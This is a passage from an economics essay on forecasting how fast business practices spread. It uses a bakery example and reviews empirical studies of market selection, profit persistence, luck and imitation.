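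The distinction matters for any practice that firms can adopt by degrees. In the stabilizing row of the bakery table, bakeries that bake everything to order lose share as fast as those that bake nothing to order, and the town is heading for a mixture of the two methods in every shop. A forecaster who counts any bakery that bakes at least half its bread to order as a user would see users' share of sales rise from 67% to 74% in ten years, and might wrongly conclude that the practice will take the whole market.

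## How strongly markets reward better firms with growth

A forecaster can estimate the growth response, a, only from evidence on real industries. Economists have looked for a link between advantage and growth in data on tens of thousands of firms. Some split an industry's productivity growth into selection and learning, while others test directly whether firms with higher productivity or profit grow faster.

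### Selection's share of productivity growth

Dosi and colleagues compared 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2000 to 2007 (Germany from 2001). All had at least 20 employees, and the American firms were all publicly listed. For each industry, the researchers calculated how much of the growth in output per worker came from employment moving to more productive firms.

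| Country | Firms | Selection's share of productivity growth, median industry |
|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% |

Learning accounted for nearly all the rest. The data did not distinguish firms that opened or closed from firms with missing records, so the split covers only firms present in consecutive years.

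Dosi and colleagues found that selection was not consistently strongest in the two countries with the freest markets, or in fast-moving industries. In textiles, selection supplied 57% of productivity growth in France but had a negative effect in Germany, the UK and the US. In computers and electronics, it supplied 51% in the UK and −3% in Germany. When they ranked industries by the strength of selection, only the German and American rankings clearly resembled each other.

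Shares like these are fragile. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, makes a similar split for Italian firms from 1991 to 2004 and French firms from 1989 to 2004, weighting firms first by employment and then by sales. The table gives the selection effect averaged across industries and years.

| Country | Weighted by employment | Weighted by sales |
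|---|---|---|
| Italy | 41% | −30% |
| France | 63% | 12% |

In Italy, the measured contribution of selection to productivity growth changes from large and positive to large and negative when firms are weighted by sales instead of employment. This is partly because temporary staff shortages make selection by employment look stronger than it is. It is also because selection's share is its contribution divided by total productivity growth, which can be close to zero. If selection adds 1 point to an industry's productivity and learning subtracts 0.9, the industry gains 0.1 points and selection's share is 1,000%. In the Italian stone-cutting industry, the average share was 918% with employment weights and −367% with sales weights. A few industries like this can dominate an average, so the medians that Dosi and colleagues report are more trustworthy.

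### The length of the interval

The results also depend on how far apart the two censuses are. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's figure of 85% for American plants covered five years, but they generally found little selection over ten years. Holm reports that John Baldwin and Wulong Gu found that selection dominated in Canadian manufacturing from 1973 to 1979 but was negligible in the two longer periods that followed.

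Holm tested the effect of the interval using data on Danish firms. Output per worker rose by 16.8% from 2000 to 2008, and he split this rise twice, once by comparing 2000 directly with 2008 and once by adding up eight yearly comparisons.

| Source of growth (points) | One eight-year comparison | Eight yearly comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among firms in an industry | 4.8 | 17.2 |
| Learning | 4.9 | −3.7 |
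| Entry | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Exit | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Selection among industries | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Selection among firms supplied 28% of the growth by the first method, which compares firms over a long period, and more than 100% by the second, which uses yearly figures. Holm expected a gap in this direction because long comparisons miss selection that happens within the period. That is probably part of the reason, but the yearly figures also pick up temporary staff shortages. When a short-staffed firm hires, measured selection rises and measured learning falls in that year. The negative learning effect is what we would expect if this were common. The true share presumably lies between the two estimates.

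New Danish firms tended to start out less productive than their industry, so entry lowered average productivity in the yearly comparisons. Entry appears to raise the average substantially in the long comparison, which includes only the newcomers that survived. Closures raised the average in both comparisons, but more in the yearly one, because a firm's productivity predicts closure next year better than closure seven years later.

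For a forecaster, the amount that selection among firms adds to productivity growth is more useful than its share of that growth. In Denmark, selection added about 0.3 points a year from 1992 to 1999 and about 0.5 points a year from 2000 to 2010. Its share still fell from 64% to 22%, because productivity as a whole grew much faster in the second period.

Holm also found that selection varied with the business cycle. It added almost 4 points a year in the stagnant years from 2000 to 2003, but only about 1 point a year in the expansion up to 2007 and in the contraction after it. He suggests that firms are able to experiment in good times, that a sudden contraction harms good and bad firms alike, and that selection is strongest when firms have to carry idle capacity for a long time. He calls this analysis exploratory, and it covers only one cycle.

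### From productivity to profit to growth

A productivity split gives only indirect evidence about growth. Bottazzi and colleagues therefore also examined the links from productivity to profit and from profit to growth separately. They measured growth by sales, and profit by the gross operating margin, the share of sales left after a firm pays for its inputs and workers.

They first compared firms within a single year, 2004. They sorted the firms in an industry by productivity into 15 groups of equal size and calculated each group's average profit margin and growth. Profit margins rose clearly with productivity, but growth didn't rise with either productivity or profit margins. A flat line fit the growth data well in the industries they plotted, textile weaving and machine tools, and they report the same result for other industries and years.

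The second test compared each firm with itself over time. The regression included a constant for each firm, which absorbed its permanent differences from other firms, and measured whether the firm grew faster in years when its margin was higher. Firms did grow faster in those years. All 74 estimates, 42 for Italian industries and 32 for French ones, were positive, and all but two were statistically significant.

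Each coefficient in this regression is a growth response, the extra points of growth that go with an extra point of margin. Most lie between 0.3 and 1.4. The median is 0.72 in Italy and 0.80 in France.

Even so, profit accounted for little of the differences in firms' growth. Bottazzi and colleagues summarise the strength of each link with an index, S². Its averages are as follows.

| Link | Italy | France |
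|---|---|---|
| Productivity and profit margin | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Productivity and growth | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Profit margin and growth | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Their paper defines the index in two ways. In the formula, it is a share of the total variance of growth, and profit accounts for 10% of that variance in Italy and 7% in France. In the text, they call it a share of the variance that the whole regression explains, including the firms' constants. On that reading, profit accounts for about 3% of the variance of growth in Italy and 1.5% in France. The link between profit and growth is weak on either reading, and the link between productivity and profit is several times stronger.

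### Does profit cause the growth?

The yearly growth responses are probably too high, because profit can raise growth but growth can also raise profit. Suppose a bakery has sales of £100,000 a year. It spends £60,000 on flour and other costs that vary with output, and £30,000 on rent and permanent staff, which leaves a margin of 10%. New houses go up nearby and sales rise by 10%. The variable costs rise to £66,000 and the other costs stay the same, so the bakery makes £14,000 on sales of £110,000, a margin of 12.7%. In the data, an extra 2.7 points of margin go with 10 points of growth, a growth response of 3.7, even if the owner reinvests nothing.

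Averaging over several years should reduce this problem, since the bakery will eventually hire more staff or move to bigger premises. Bottazzi and colleagues divided their data into three periods of four or five years and compared each firm's averages across the periods. The median growth response fell to 0.31 in Italy and 0.45 in France, and 12 of the 74 estimates were now negative.

Random errors in yearly profit figures would make the yearly response too low, so averaging would have raised it. Since the response instead fell by around half, the yearly figures must contain a good deal of short-lived movement in which sales and margins rise together.

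In a 2007 article, Alex Coad examined whether profit raises French manufacturers' growth in later years, using methods meant to deal with this two-way influence. He found a small positive effect, according to Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*. Bottazzi and colleagues describe the same result as no robust association.

Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri list 13 studies of profit and growth, including Coad's and the one by Bottazzi and colleagues. Six report that profit explains some growth, six report no effect or almost none, and one, on South Korean companies, reports a negative effect. The studies use different measures of profit, countries and methods, so counting their results can't settle the question. Still, if profit generally had a strong effect on growth, six of the 13 studies would be unlikely to find almost no effect.

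### Being better and getting better

Dosi and colleagues regressed firms' sales growth on both this year's productivity and last year's. For the four countries together, a firm's sales grow about 2 percentage points faster if its productivity is 10% higher this year, and about 2 points slower if its productivity was 10% higher last year.

The two effects cancel for a firm whose productivity lead stays the same. A bakery that has been 30% more productive than average for years gains 6 points of growth from this year's lead and loses 6 because of last year's, so it grows no faster than average. A bakery that becomes 10% more productive this year grows 2 points faster this year and then returns to average growth. When the researchers separated the two parts, changes in productivity, rather than levels, accounted for nearly all the explained growth in almost every industry.

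Productivity explained between 14% and 19% of the variance in growth in each country's median industry, mostly in this form. If the pattern applies to a practice, it counts against the time formula. A practice that raised its users' productivity by 10% would raise each user's sales once, by about 2%, and the odds of the practice would then stop rising.

Dosi and colleagues offer an explanation under which markets could still be selecting better firms. An industry in official statistics often contains several markets. Fiat, Audi and Ferrari, for example, all belong to the car industry but hardly compete with one another. Suppose two craft bakeries earn £20 and £30 for each hour of work, and two bread factories earn £70 and £80. In each pair, the better firm grows by 5% and the other doesn't grow. Productivity then explains all the differences in growth within each market. If a researcher pools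 the four firms, productivity explains only 4% of the differences, because the growing craft bakery is much less productive than the stagnant factory. An improvement would still help a firm against its real competitors, so changes in productivity would predict growth even where levels don't.

Another, less hopeful explanation is that higher sales raise measured productivity. If the same bakers sell 10% more bread, output per worker rises with sales, and the regression will link the two even if productivity did nothing to attract customers. Dosi and colleagues acknowledge that this effect would make their estimates too high. Only better data on which firms share customers could separate the two explanations.

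They also smoothed out yearly fluctuations by relating each firm's average growth from 2004 to 2007 to its average productivity in that period and the one before. Over this longer period, productivity still explained only about 10% of the variance in growth in France and the UK and about 15% in Germany and the US.

### New firms and firms that close

Most of these studies follow established manufacturers, and selection might be harsher on young firms. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri used a survey that followed American businesses from their founding in 2004 until 2011 and recorded whether they closed. They had enough data to study the growth of 863 firms in all kinds of industries.

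The pattern was much the same. Labour productivity explained about 20% of the variance of growth, almost entirely through changes in productivity, while profitability explained about 1.4%. An extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with less than a hundredth of a point of extra growth in the same year. Start-ups often grow on savings and loans while they earn little, so current profit may be a less informative measure for them than for established firms.

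Selection on productivity was weaker in high-technology industries, where changes in productivity explained 11% of the variance, than in other industries, where they explained 20%. The paper suggests that an innovative firm may need years before its work pays off, and that lenders can fund it until then. It also cites Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found in 2016 that the link between productivity and growth had weakened since the early 2000s among young high-technology firms in the US, compared with other young firms. The growth response can evidently change over time, so European figures that end in 2004 or 2007 may be out of date.

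Regressions on growth leave out firms that close, and markets may select most strongly through closure. The table shows how many of the new American firms in each fifth closed each year.

| Fifth | Closed, sorted by productivity | Closed, sorted by profitability |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Second | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Middle | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Fourth | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Highest | 4.3% | 5.7% |

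The least productive fifth of firms closed at twice the rate of the most productive fifth. If the two groups had equal sales and their surviving firms grew equally fast, closures alone would make the most productive group's sales grow about 5 percentage points a year faster. That is as large as many of the selection coefficients used in earlier examples. The real gap is probably smaller, since firms that close tend to be small.

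Still, more than 90% of the least productive firms survived each year, and 29% of the firms that closed came from the top two fifths. Martin Baily, Charles Hulten and David Campbell had found almost the same proportion among American manufacturing plants in the 1970s. Javier Gimeno and colleagues argued in 1997 that each owner has a personal threshold for closing, so one with good prospects elsewhere may close a decent business while another who loves the work keeps a poor one going. After other influences were allowed for, productivity still improved a firm's chances of survival, but it explained only a modest part of the differences, and profitability had no significant effect.

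### Weak selection, or noisy growth?

Bottazzi and colleagues conclude that markets do not select very effectively among firms. In their view, firms differ so much in how far they want to expand, and customers and lenders respond so weakly to efficiency, that good and mediocre firms can coexist for a long time. They say their data cover too short a period to settle what happens over decades.

Selection can be strong even when it explains a low share of the variance in growth, because the growth of individual firms is extremely noisy. Dosi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of yearly sales growth within an industry averages about 20 points in France and 40 points in the UK. If half of an industry's firms use a practice that makes them grow 10 points a year faster than the others, selection is strong enough to take the practice from 1% to 50% of the market in 46 years. The variance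 due to the practice is 0.10² × 0.25, or 0.0025, while the total variance with a standard deviation of 20 points is 0.04, so the practice explains about 6% of the variance in growth. With a standard deviation of 40 points, it would explain less than 2%.

Selection can matter a great deal even when the share of explained variance in firms' growth is low. That share measures how well a researcher could guess one firm's growth, whereas the speed of selection depends on the average difference between groups of firms, in which the luck of individual firms largely cancels out. In Denmark from 2007 to 2010, Holm found a correlation of only 0.03 between a firm's initial productivity and its growth, but selection accounted for 83% of productivity growth in a split that treats the whole economy as one population. Firms differed so much in productivity that even a slight tendency for the more productive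 ones to grow faster raised average productivity.

The noise also makes the maximum speed implied by Fisher's principle look too high. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a practice could go from 1% to 50% of the market in about seven years at the fastest. But most of that spread doesn't last. Bottazzi and colleagues found that a French firm that outgrows its rivals by 10 points in one year outgrows them by only 1.7 points in the next, on average. If we treat growth as a lasting part plus yearly luck, the lasting part has 17% of the variance and a standard deviation of about 8 points. The shortest possible time is then about 17 years. Even that is too short, because some of what carries over into the second year will have disappeared by the third.

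However, noise can't explain everything, because it makes the growth response harder to measure without lowering it. The flat lines in the comparisons between firms, and the fall in the response over longer periods, suggest that the response itself is modest.

The measured link between productivity and growth may be weak partly because productivity figures mix efficiency with prices and industry codes mix separate markets. Both problems are worse for productivity than for a well-defined practice, so selection on a practice could be stronger than these studies suggest, but the size of the difference is unknown.

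### A range for the growth response

The estimates from multi-year averages are the best guide to a practice that a firm keeps. They compare periods when a firm's margin was higher with periods when it was lower, which is close to what happens when a firm adopts a profitable practice. Their medians are 0.31 and 0.45, so 0.4 is a reasonable central value. A low value of 0.1 allows for the flat comparisons between firms and for the many industries with estimates near or below zero. A high value of 0.8 matches the yearly estimates and allows for some measurement error.

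The forecaster multiplies the growth response by the difference in profit margin between firms that use the practice and firms that don't to get the selection coefficient, s. The table shows how many years selection alone would then take to bring a practice from 1% to 50% of the market.

| Extra profit margin of users | a = 0.1 | a = 0.4 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 919 | 230 | 115 |
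| 10 points | 460 | 115 | 57 |
| 20 points | 230 | 57 | 29 |

The largest of the three values is eight times the smallest, and the times vary by the same factor. A forecast of centuries means only that selection through reinvested profit is too slow to matter, since no practice or advantage is likely to last that long.

The range applies to gross operating margins, before a firm pays for its equipment. A bakery that replaces bakers with a machine saves wages, which raises its gross margin, but if payments for the machine use up most of the saving, little money is left for growth. The forecaster should subtract these payments before using the table. The range also comes from ordinary differences between firms, so it may not hold for a practice that raises margins by 20 points. A firm with such a practice might attract outside investors and grow faster than the table implies, or it might run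 short of customers and grow more slowly.

Closures have to be counted separately, because the estimates of the growth response cover only firms that stay in business. Suppose users' margins are 10 points higher than other firms' and the growth response is 0.4, so that surviving users grow 4 points faster than other surviving firms. If users also lose 1 point less of their sales to closures each year than other firms do, s is 5 points, and the practice takes 92 years to go from 1% to 50% instead of 115.

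## How long profit advantages last

The growth response converts a profit advantage into a growth advantage in the same year. The forecasts made with it so far assumed that the profit advantage never shrinks. That is optimistic, because rivals copy good ideas and customers' preferences change.

Suppose that firms using a practice at first outgrow other firms by 0.10 a year, and that a fraction f of this advantage survives from each year to the next. The logarithm of the odds rises by 0.10 in the first year, by 0.10 × f in the second, by 0.10 × f² in the third, and so on. The total rise never exceeds 0.10/(1 − f). The table shows the final market share of a practice that starts with 1%.

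| Advantage surviving each year | Total rise in log-odds | Final market share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 2.7% |
| 95% | 2.0 | 6.9% |
| 98% | 5.0 | 60% |

To reach half the market, the practice must keep about 97.8% of its advantage each year, so that the advantage takes 31 years to halve. Duration matters as much as size, because the total advantage accumulated over time is the starting advantage divided by the fraction lost each year. A practice that starts with an advantage of 0.20 and loses half of it every year ends with 1.5% of the market, while one that starts with 0.03 and loses 1% a year ends with 17%.

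### Mueller's method

Nobody has measured how long the profit advantages of practices last in general, but economists have studied firms' profits since the 1970s. In the textbook account, high profits attract new competitors and low profits drive investors away, so every firm should end up with a normal rate of profit. Dennis Mueller tested this in a 1977 article and a 1986 book, and most later researchers have used his method.

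The researcher first divides each firm's yearly profit by its assets and expresses the result as a deviation from the average for the whole economy, so that 0.30 means 30% above the norm. Then, for each firm separately, the researcher regresses this abnormal profit, π, on its value a year earlier:

π this year = α + λ × (π last year) + error.

The slope λ is the persistence coefficient. If nothing disturbed the firm, its profit rate would settle at a long-run value of α/(1 − λ). The economist Paul Geroski justified the equation by arguing that profits depend on the threat of entry, which depends on the profits that potential entrants saw last year.

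If a bakery has an α of 0.10, a λ of 0.5 and a profit 60% above the norm, the equation predicts that its profit will be 40% above the norm next year, then 30%, then 25%, approaching 20% in the long run. The gap between its abnormal profit and 20% halves each year. λ is the fraction of the whole abnormal profit that remains after a year only if the long-run rate is zero. A low λ therefore doesn't show that a firm's advantage is short-lived.

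### Survivors and firms that disappeared

Mueller's average coefficient in 1986 was 0.49. In 1988, Geroski and Alexis Jacquemin also found lasting profit differences. Average coefficients in later studies of various countries range from about 0.18 to 0.54.

Most of these studies followed only firms that survived, which could make profits look more stable than they are. Gschwandtner (2004), in *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run*, started instead with the 500 largest American manufacturers of 1950. She compared 85 that survived until 1999 with 72 that disappeared after at least ten years of records, and sorted each set into thirds by profit in the first three years.

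| Group | Starting profit, against the norm | Long-run profit | Average λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, top third | +47% | +35% | 0.36 |
| Survivors, middle third | +5% | +9% | 0.28 |
| Survivors, bottom third | −30% | −14% | 0.37 |
| Exiters, top third | +45% | +9% | 0.22 |
| Exiters, middle third | −5% | −19% | 0.27 |
| Exiters, bottom third | −37% | −41% | 0.19 |

The best survivors were projected to keep about three quarters of their advantage permanently, and the best exiters only a fifth. Most exiters disappeared through mergers and takeovers, and 12.5% of all exiters had long-run profits significantly above the norm, so failure was not the only reason for leaving.

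Gschwandtner's coefficients may be too low. She kept only firms whose records passed a test showing that shocks to their profits fade, which removed about 40% of the survivors she tested and most of the exiters. Firms with very persistent profits are the most likely to fail this test. However, she reports that results for all 187 survivors were not substantially different. Short records also lower the estimated coefficient, by about 0.12 when the true value is 0.5 and the record covers 20 years. Since the exiters had shorter records, this could explain some of the gap between their coefficients and those of the survivors.

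In *Successful in the Long Run*, Hirsch (2018) analysed 36 studies together and concluded that abnormal profits persist to a "mediocre" degree. He also found that published results are biased towards persistence, so the true degree may be lower. Estimates varied by country, period and statistical method.

### Why some coefficients are near 0.95

Bottazzi and colleagues found an average coefficient of 0.94 for the profit margins of Italian firms and 0.97 for French ones. At face value, a French firm would still have 74% of its abnormal margin after ten years, while a firm with Gschwandtner's 0.34 would have almost none.

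Much of the difference comes from the constant α. Mueller gives each firm its own, whereas Bottazzi and colleagues fitted a simple equation to each industry. Suppose half of all bakeries settle at 10 points above the norm and half at 10 points below. Each also has temporary ups and downs, with a standard deviation of 5 points, half of which carry over into the next year. Separate regressions give a λ of 0.5. A single regression for all the bakeries gives 0.9, because it counts the permanent gaps as persistence. (The permanent gaps have a variance of 100 and the temporary ones a variance of 25. Of the total of 125, 100 + 12.5 carries over.)

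Both numbers understate how long a lead lasts. After ten years, an average bakery still has 80% of its lead, whereas 0.5 implies that it has almost nothing left and 0.9 implies that it has 35%.

The choice of profit measure probably matters too. Bottazzi and colleagues used gross margins. A firm with a lot of machinery needs a high gross margin every year to break even, so some of the persistence in these figures does not reflect a profit advantage.

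Estimates of profit persistence depend on the method used, even for the same firms. *On Modelling the Persistence of Profits in the Long Run* applied two methods to 156 American companies from 1950 to 1999. Under Mueller's equation, 46% of them had not converged on the norm, compared with nearly 70% under a method that allows for more complicated trends. *Profit Persistence and Stock Returns* (Gschwandtner and Hauser, 2013) reports that Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, who looked at more than 2,000 American firms over 32 years, found that profitability moves about 38% of the way back to the mean each year, so about 62% of the gap remains after a year.

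Economists also disagree about whether firms settle at different profit rates. In thirty years of data, a permanent gap is hard to distinguish from a very slow return to a shared average. Gschwandtner rejected the hypothesis that all firms converge on one rate, both for firms that survived and for those that exited. By contrast, Mundt, Milaković and Alfarano (2014), in *Gibrat's Law Redux*, found that a model with a single average fitted 522 American firms that lasted from 1980 to 2011. In their model, firms differ only in how fast they return to that average, and the slowest were large, diversified and capital-intensive.

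Splitting an advantage into a lasting part and a fading part gives a safer forecast than putting λ into the formula 0.10/(1 − f). If an advantage of 0.10 behaves like the profits of Gschwandtner's best survivors, about 0.075 of the 0.10 lasts. The fading part adds a total of 0.04 to the log-odds, and the practice goes from 1% to 50% of the market in 61 years, compared with 46 if the whole advantage lasted. If the advantage behaves like the profits of the best exiters, 0.02 lasts, and the same rise takes about 225 years.

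Even 61 years is optimistic as a general rule, because a firm's lasting profit may come from a patent, a brand or a good site, and the firms that survive are the ones that did well.

### Large American firms since 1971

Many economists believe that the biggest American firms have become harder to displace. *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits* (Frank and Gao, 2025) tests this with publicly traded firms from 1971 to 2022. It sorts firms into fifths by their profit after taxes and the cost of the funds tied up in the firm, then checks where they rank five years later.

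Of the firms in the top fifth by profit, 33% were still there after five years, 30% had left the data, and the rest had dropped to a lower fifth. From 2000 onwards, 33% stayed in the top fifth and 32% left the data, so top profits have become no more secure. Size lasts much longer than profit, as 70% of the largest fifth of firms were still in the top fifth by size five years later.

The most profitable firms in Japan kept their place more often than those in America, almost entirely because fewer of them disappeared through failure or takeover. In Japan, 41% of the leaders kept their place and 12% left the data, while 28% left in the comparable American figures. Among the firms that remained, 47% of the Japanese leaders and 46% of the American ones were still at the top.

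These figures also help to choose between high and low coefficients. If profit rates followed a bell curve, their correlation over five years would have to be about 0.55, equivalent to 0.89 a year, for 47% of the remaining leaders to stay at the top. With a yearly coefficient of 0.34 and no permanent differences between firms, the five-year correlation would be close to zero, and only about a fifth of the remaining leaders would still be at the top. Lasting differences between firms must therefore be substantial.

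### Growth fades faster than profit

Growth advantages disappear much sooner than profit advantages. Bottazzi and colleagues found a yearly coefficient of only 0.19 for growth in Italy, close to the French figure. Mundt and colleagues found no significant link between American firms' growth in one year and their growth in the next. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok found no more persistence in long-term earnings growth than chance would produce.

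If a practice's growth advantage faded at the Italian rate, it would add only 0.12 to the log-odds in total, and the practice would stop at 1.1% of the market. Both figures are probably too low, because the noise in individual firms' growth averages out across a group of users. But a growth advantage may not last as long as the profit behind it, so a forecaster would do better to measure how much faster users grow than other firms in each of several successive years.

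### Weak competition or hard-to-copy advantages

Lasting profits may mean that competition is too weak to erase them. A firm protected by barriers to entry may earn a high margin for decades without growing, perhaps because it keeps output low to hold up its price. Its market share doesn't change, so selection has no effect.

Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner (2008), in *Explaining the persistence of profits*, offer some support for this view. They let persistence vary over time, since an industry can change a great deal in fifty years, and found that American firms' profits lasted longer in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the output. The survival of weak firms also supports this view. After half a century, the worst-performing survivors in Gschwandtner's sample were still heading for profits 14% below the norm, which strong competition should not have allowed.

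Alternatively, profits may last because rivals can't easily copy what produces them, such as a bakery's skilled staff or its reputation. In that case, persistence gives selection more time to work. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner also found that profits were less persistent in firms with larger market shares, which doesn't fit well with the view that market power makes profits last.

Gschwandtner suggests that the fall in the average coefficient from Mueller's 0.49 to 0.34 reflects stronger competition after the United States opened up to imports. Stronger competition may speed up selection by moving customers to better firms faster, but it also shortens the time each advantage lasts. If the growth response and the yearly loss of advantage both double, the practice reaches the same final share sooner.

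Profit data alone can't show which explanation is right, so it helps to check whether firms with lasting profits also gain market share. The modest growth responses found so far suggest that many don't. A forecaster who sees a lasting profit advantage should therefore check whether the firm is protected from competition before predicting growth.

### Luck

Part of any high profit is luck. Gschwandtner sorted firms by their profits in the first three years, and any group chosen for three good years includes firms that were just lucky. Their profits would have fallen back even if competitors had done nothing. Ivey Business Journal's *Where Have You Gone, Joe DiMaggio* makes the related point that a run of success is remarkable only if chance would seldom produce it. If firms were ranked at random each year, about 4 in 500 would be in the top fifth three years running.

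Luck weakens selection because a lucky firm can reinvest its profit just as a firm with a better practice can. When luck changes every year, its effects largely cancel out. When it lasts, an ordinary firm can keep growing for decades, as a bakery might if a new railway station opened next door. In a small population, lasting luck can decide which practice wins.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show in *When More Selection is Worse* that lasting luck can even reverse the effect of selection. They simulated 50 firms, each equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A firm's performance was its skill (1 or 0) plus a luck term fixed when the firm was founded. In each period the worst 10% of firms closed, and new ones, half of them skilled on average, replaced them.

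The proportion of skilled firms kept rising when luck followed a bell curve. When luck followed a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common, the proportion rose at first and then fell back towards 50%. As weak firms close, the performance needed to survive rises. The next table shows how this affects the percentage of skilled firms among those above each performance level, calculated from the two distributions.

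| Performance needed | Luck follows a bell curve | Luck has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 53% |

An unskilled firm needs luck of 10 to perform at 10, and a skilled firm needs luck of 9. If luck follows a bell curve, luck of 9 is thousands of times more likely than luck of 10. With the long tail, the two are almost equally likely, so a performance of 10 is very weak evidence of skill.

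The reversal disappears if luck is drawn again every period, because skill then improves a firm's chance of survival each time. If a skilled firm has a 95% chance of surviving each period and an unskilled one 88%, then after ten periods 60% of the skilled firms remain but only 28% of the unskilled. In a version where luck accumulates from year to year, Denrell and colleagues found that the proportion of skilled firms eventually falls if enough firms fail each period, so tougher selection can leave an industry with worse firms.

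Real markets probably don't meet these conditions. Mundt and colleagues found that profit rates come close to a distribution whose tails are fatter than a bell curve's. Those tails aren't long enough to make the proportion of skilled survivors fall, so it would level off instead. Growth rates have longer tails, but a firm's growth rate doesn't persist from one year to the next. Mundt and colleagues studied only firms that survived for more than thirty years, however, so their data can't show how luck affected the firms that closed.

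Luck can more plausibly last through a firm's size. Size is the sum of past growth, so one lucky year can leave a firm larger for decades. Some researchers argue that large firms are sheltered from selection. If so, early luck could keep a mediocre firm and its practices in business. To guard against mistaking such a firm's luck for the merit of its practice, a forecaster can leave out the practice's largest user and check whether the others still outgrow their rivals.

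## Adding imitation to growth

At a growth response of 0.4, a practice that adds 10 percentage points to its users' profit margins has an s of 0.04. Selection alone would take 115 years to bring it from 1% to 50% of the market, and most rivals would copy it before then.

### The combined equation

Imagine that every baker who bakes in advance visits one other bakery each year, chosen at random but with bigger bakeries more likely in proportion to their sales. The chance that she finds order baking there is x, the practice share. If she finds it, she adopts it with probability q. Bakers like her have a share 1 − x of the town's sales, so copying moves q x(1 − x) of the market to the practice each year. Growth adds s x(1 − x), as in the replicator equation. Together they give

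dx/dt = (s + q) x (1 − x).

The equation has the same form as before, so the time formula still works with s + q in place of s. The imitation rate, q, is the yearly rate at which copying raises the odds of the practice. If some users also go back to the old way, q is the rate of copying minus the rate of going back.

With s at 0.04 and q at 0.30, the practice goes from 1% to 50% in about 13.5 years, instead of 115 without copying. Copying supplies 0.30/0.34, or 88%, of the gain at every moment, and so 43 of the 49 percentage points. In the Price equation, those 43 points fall under the learning effect. Andersen also includes innovation, other learning and random drift in that term, so a forecaster can't tell from its size how much copying took place.

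This split assumes yearly censuses. Comparing only the first and last years would attribute just 0.6 of the 49 points to selection, because all the growth of bakeries after they switched would count as learning.

The table shows how many years the practice takes to go from 1% to 50% at other values.

| s | No copying | q = 0.05 | q = 0.10 | q = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 92 | 46 | 15.3 |
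| 0.04 | 115 | 51 | 33 | 13.5 |
| 0.10 | 46 | 31 | 23 | 11.5 |

When firms copy quickly, the growth advantage hardly affects the forecast. Raising the growth advantage s from 0 to 0.10 shortens the predicted time by 61 years if the copying rate q is 0.05, but by only four years if q is 0.30.

### How fast firms copy

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected some of the first good evidence on copying in a 1961 article that followed 12 innovations in four industries. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, reports that half the firms in an industry took 5 to 10 years on average to begin using an important innovation, with wide variation. If the innovator was one of 20 major firms, this implies that the odds of use rose at a rate of about 0.3 to 0.6 a year. Mansfield counted each firm once however much it grew, so these rates reflect copying almost entirely. A q of 0.30 is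 at the slow end of his range, though ordinary practices probably spread more slowly than important innovations.

A firm that has begun to use a practice may use it for only a small part of its output. Metcalfe calls firms' decisions to use a practice "adoption" and the practice's share of output "diffusion", and diffusion can lag far behind adoption. In Mansfield's study of American railroads, more than 70% of 30 randomly chosen companies took over eight years to replace steam with diesel completely, and 10% took more than 14 years. The combined equation assumes that a firm switches all at once, so a forecaster should record what fraction of each firm's sales involves the practice.

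Mansfield also found that profitability and capital cost accounted for about nine tenths of the differences in how fast innovations spread. Twelve innovations are a small sample, but the result suggests that firms adopt expensive equipment mainly because it is profitable.

### Models in which firms grow, copy and invent

Metcalfe argues that s and q seldom stay constant, because diffusion changes them. Firms that want a new machine can't get it faster than its makers can build it. If order baking needs a special oven, and the number in use can grow by at most 15% a year, the practice will take at least about 28 years to spread from 1% to 50%, however much bakers want it. A shortage raises the price of the oven, which makes order baking less profitable and slows copying. As the makers expand, the oven gets cheaper and better. Makers of the old ovens may improve theirs too, as builders of sailing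 ships did when steamships appeared.

Better versions of a practice also compete with earlier ones. The economist Katsuhito Iwai studied this problem in a two-part article. *Schumpeterian dynamics* (Iwai, 1984), the first part, covers innovation and imitation, and the second adds the growth of firms. In *Towards a Disequilibrium Theory of Long-run Profits*, Iwai (1998) concludes that an industry whose firms grow, copy and invent never settles on one best technology. It approaches what he calls a statistical equilibrium, in which the firms' technologies keep changing but the relative gaps in efficiency between firms keep the same pattern, and profits above the normal rate never disappear.

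This can happen through copying and invention alone, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a better baking method appears every ten years, in bakeries that have 1% of sales and already use the previous best method. Bakers copy any better method they see, with q at 0.30. Whenever a new method appears, it has 1% of sales, the one before it has 16%, the one before that 63%, the next 19%, and older methods the last 1%. Ten years later, the percentages are the same but every method has moved down one place. Efficient and inefficient bakeries always coexist, even though bakers copy as fast as before.

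Each method in this example peaks at 64% of the market. If new methods came every five years, each would peak at only 36%. The formula would still predict a 50% share within about 15 years, but for the method and its successors combined. A forecaster has to decide beforehand whether an improved version counts as the same practice.

Polterovich and Henkin, in *An Evolutionary Model with Interaction between Development and Adoption of New Technologies*, solve a related model of innovation and imitation exactly. Whatever mix of efficiency levels the industry starts with, it converges on a logistic wave that moves towards higher efficiency. They suggest this explains the S-shaped curves researchers often see.

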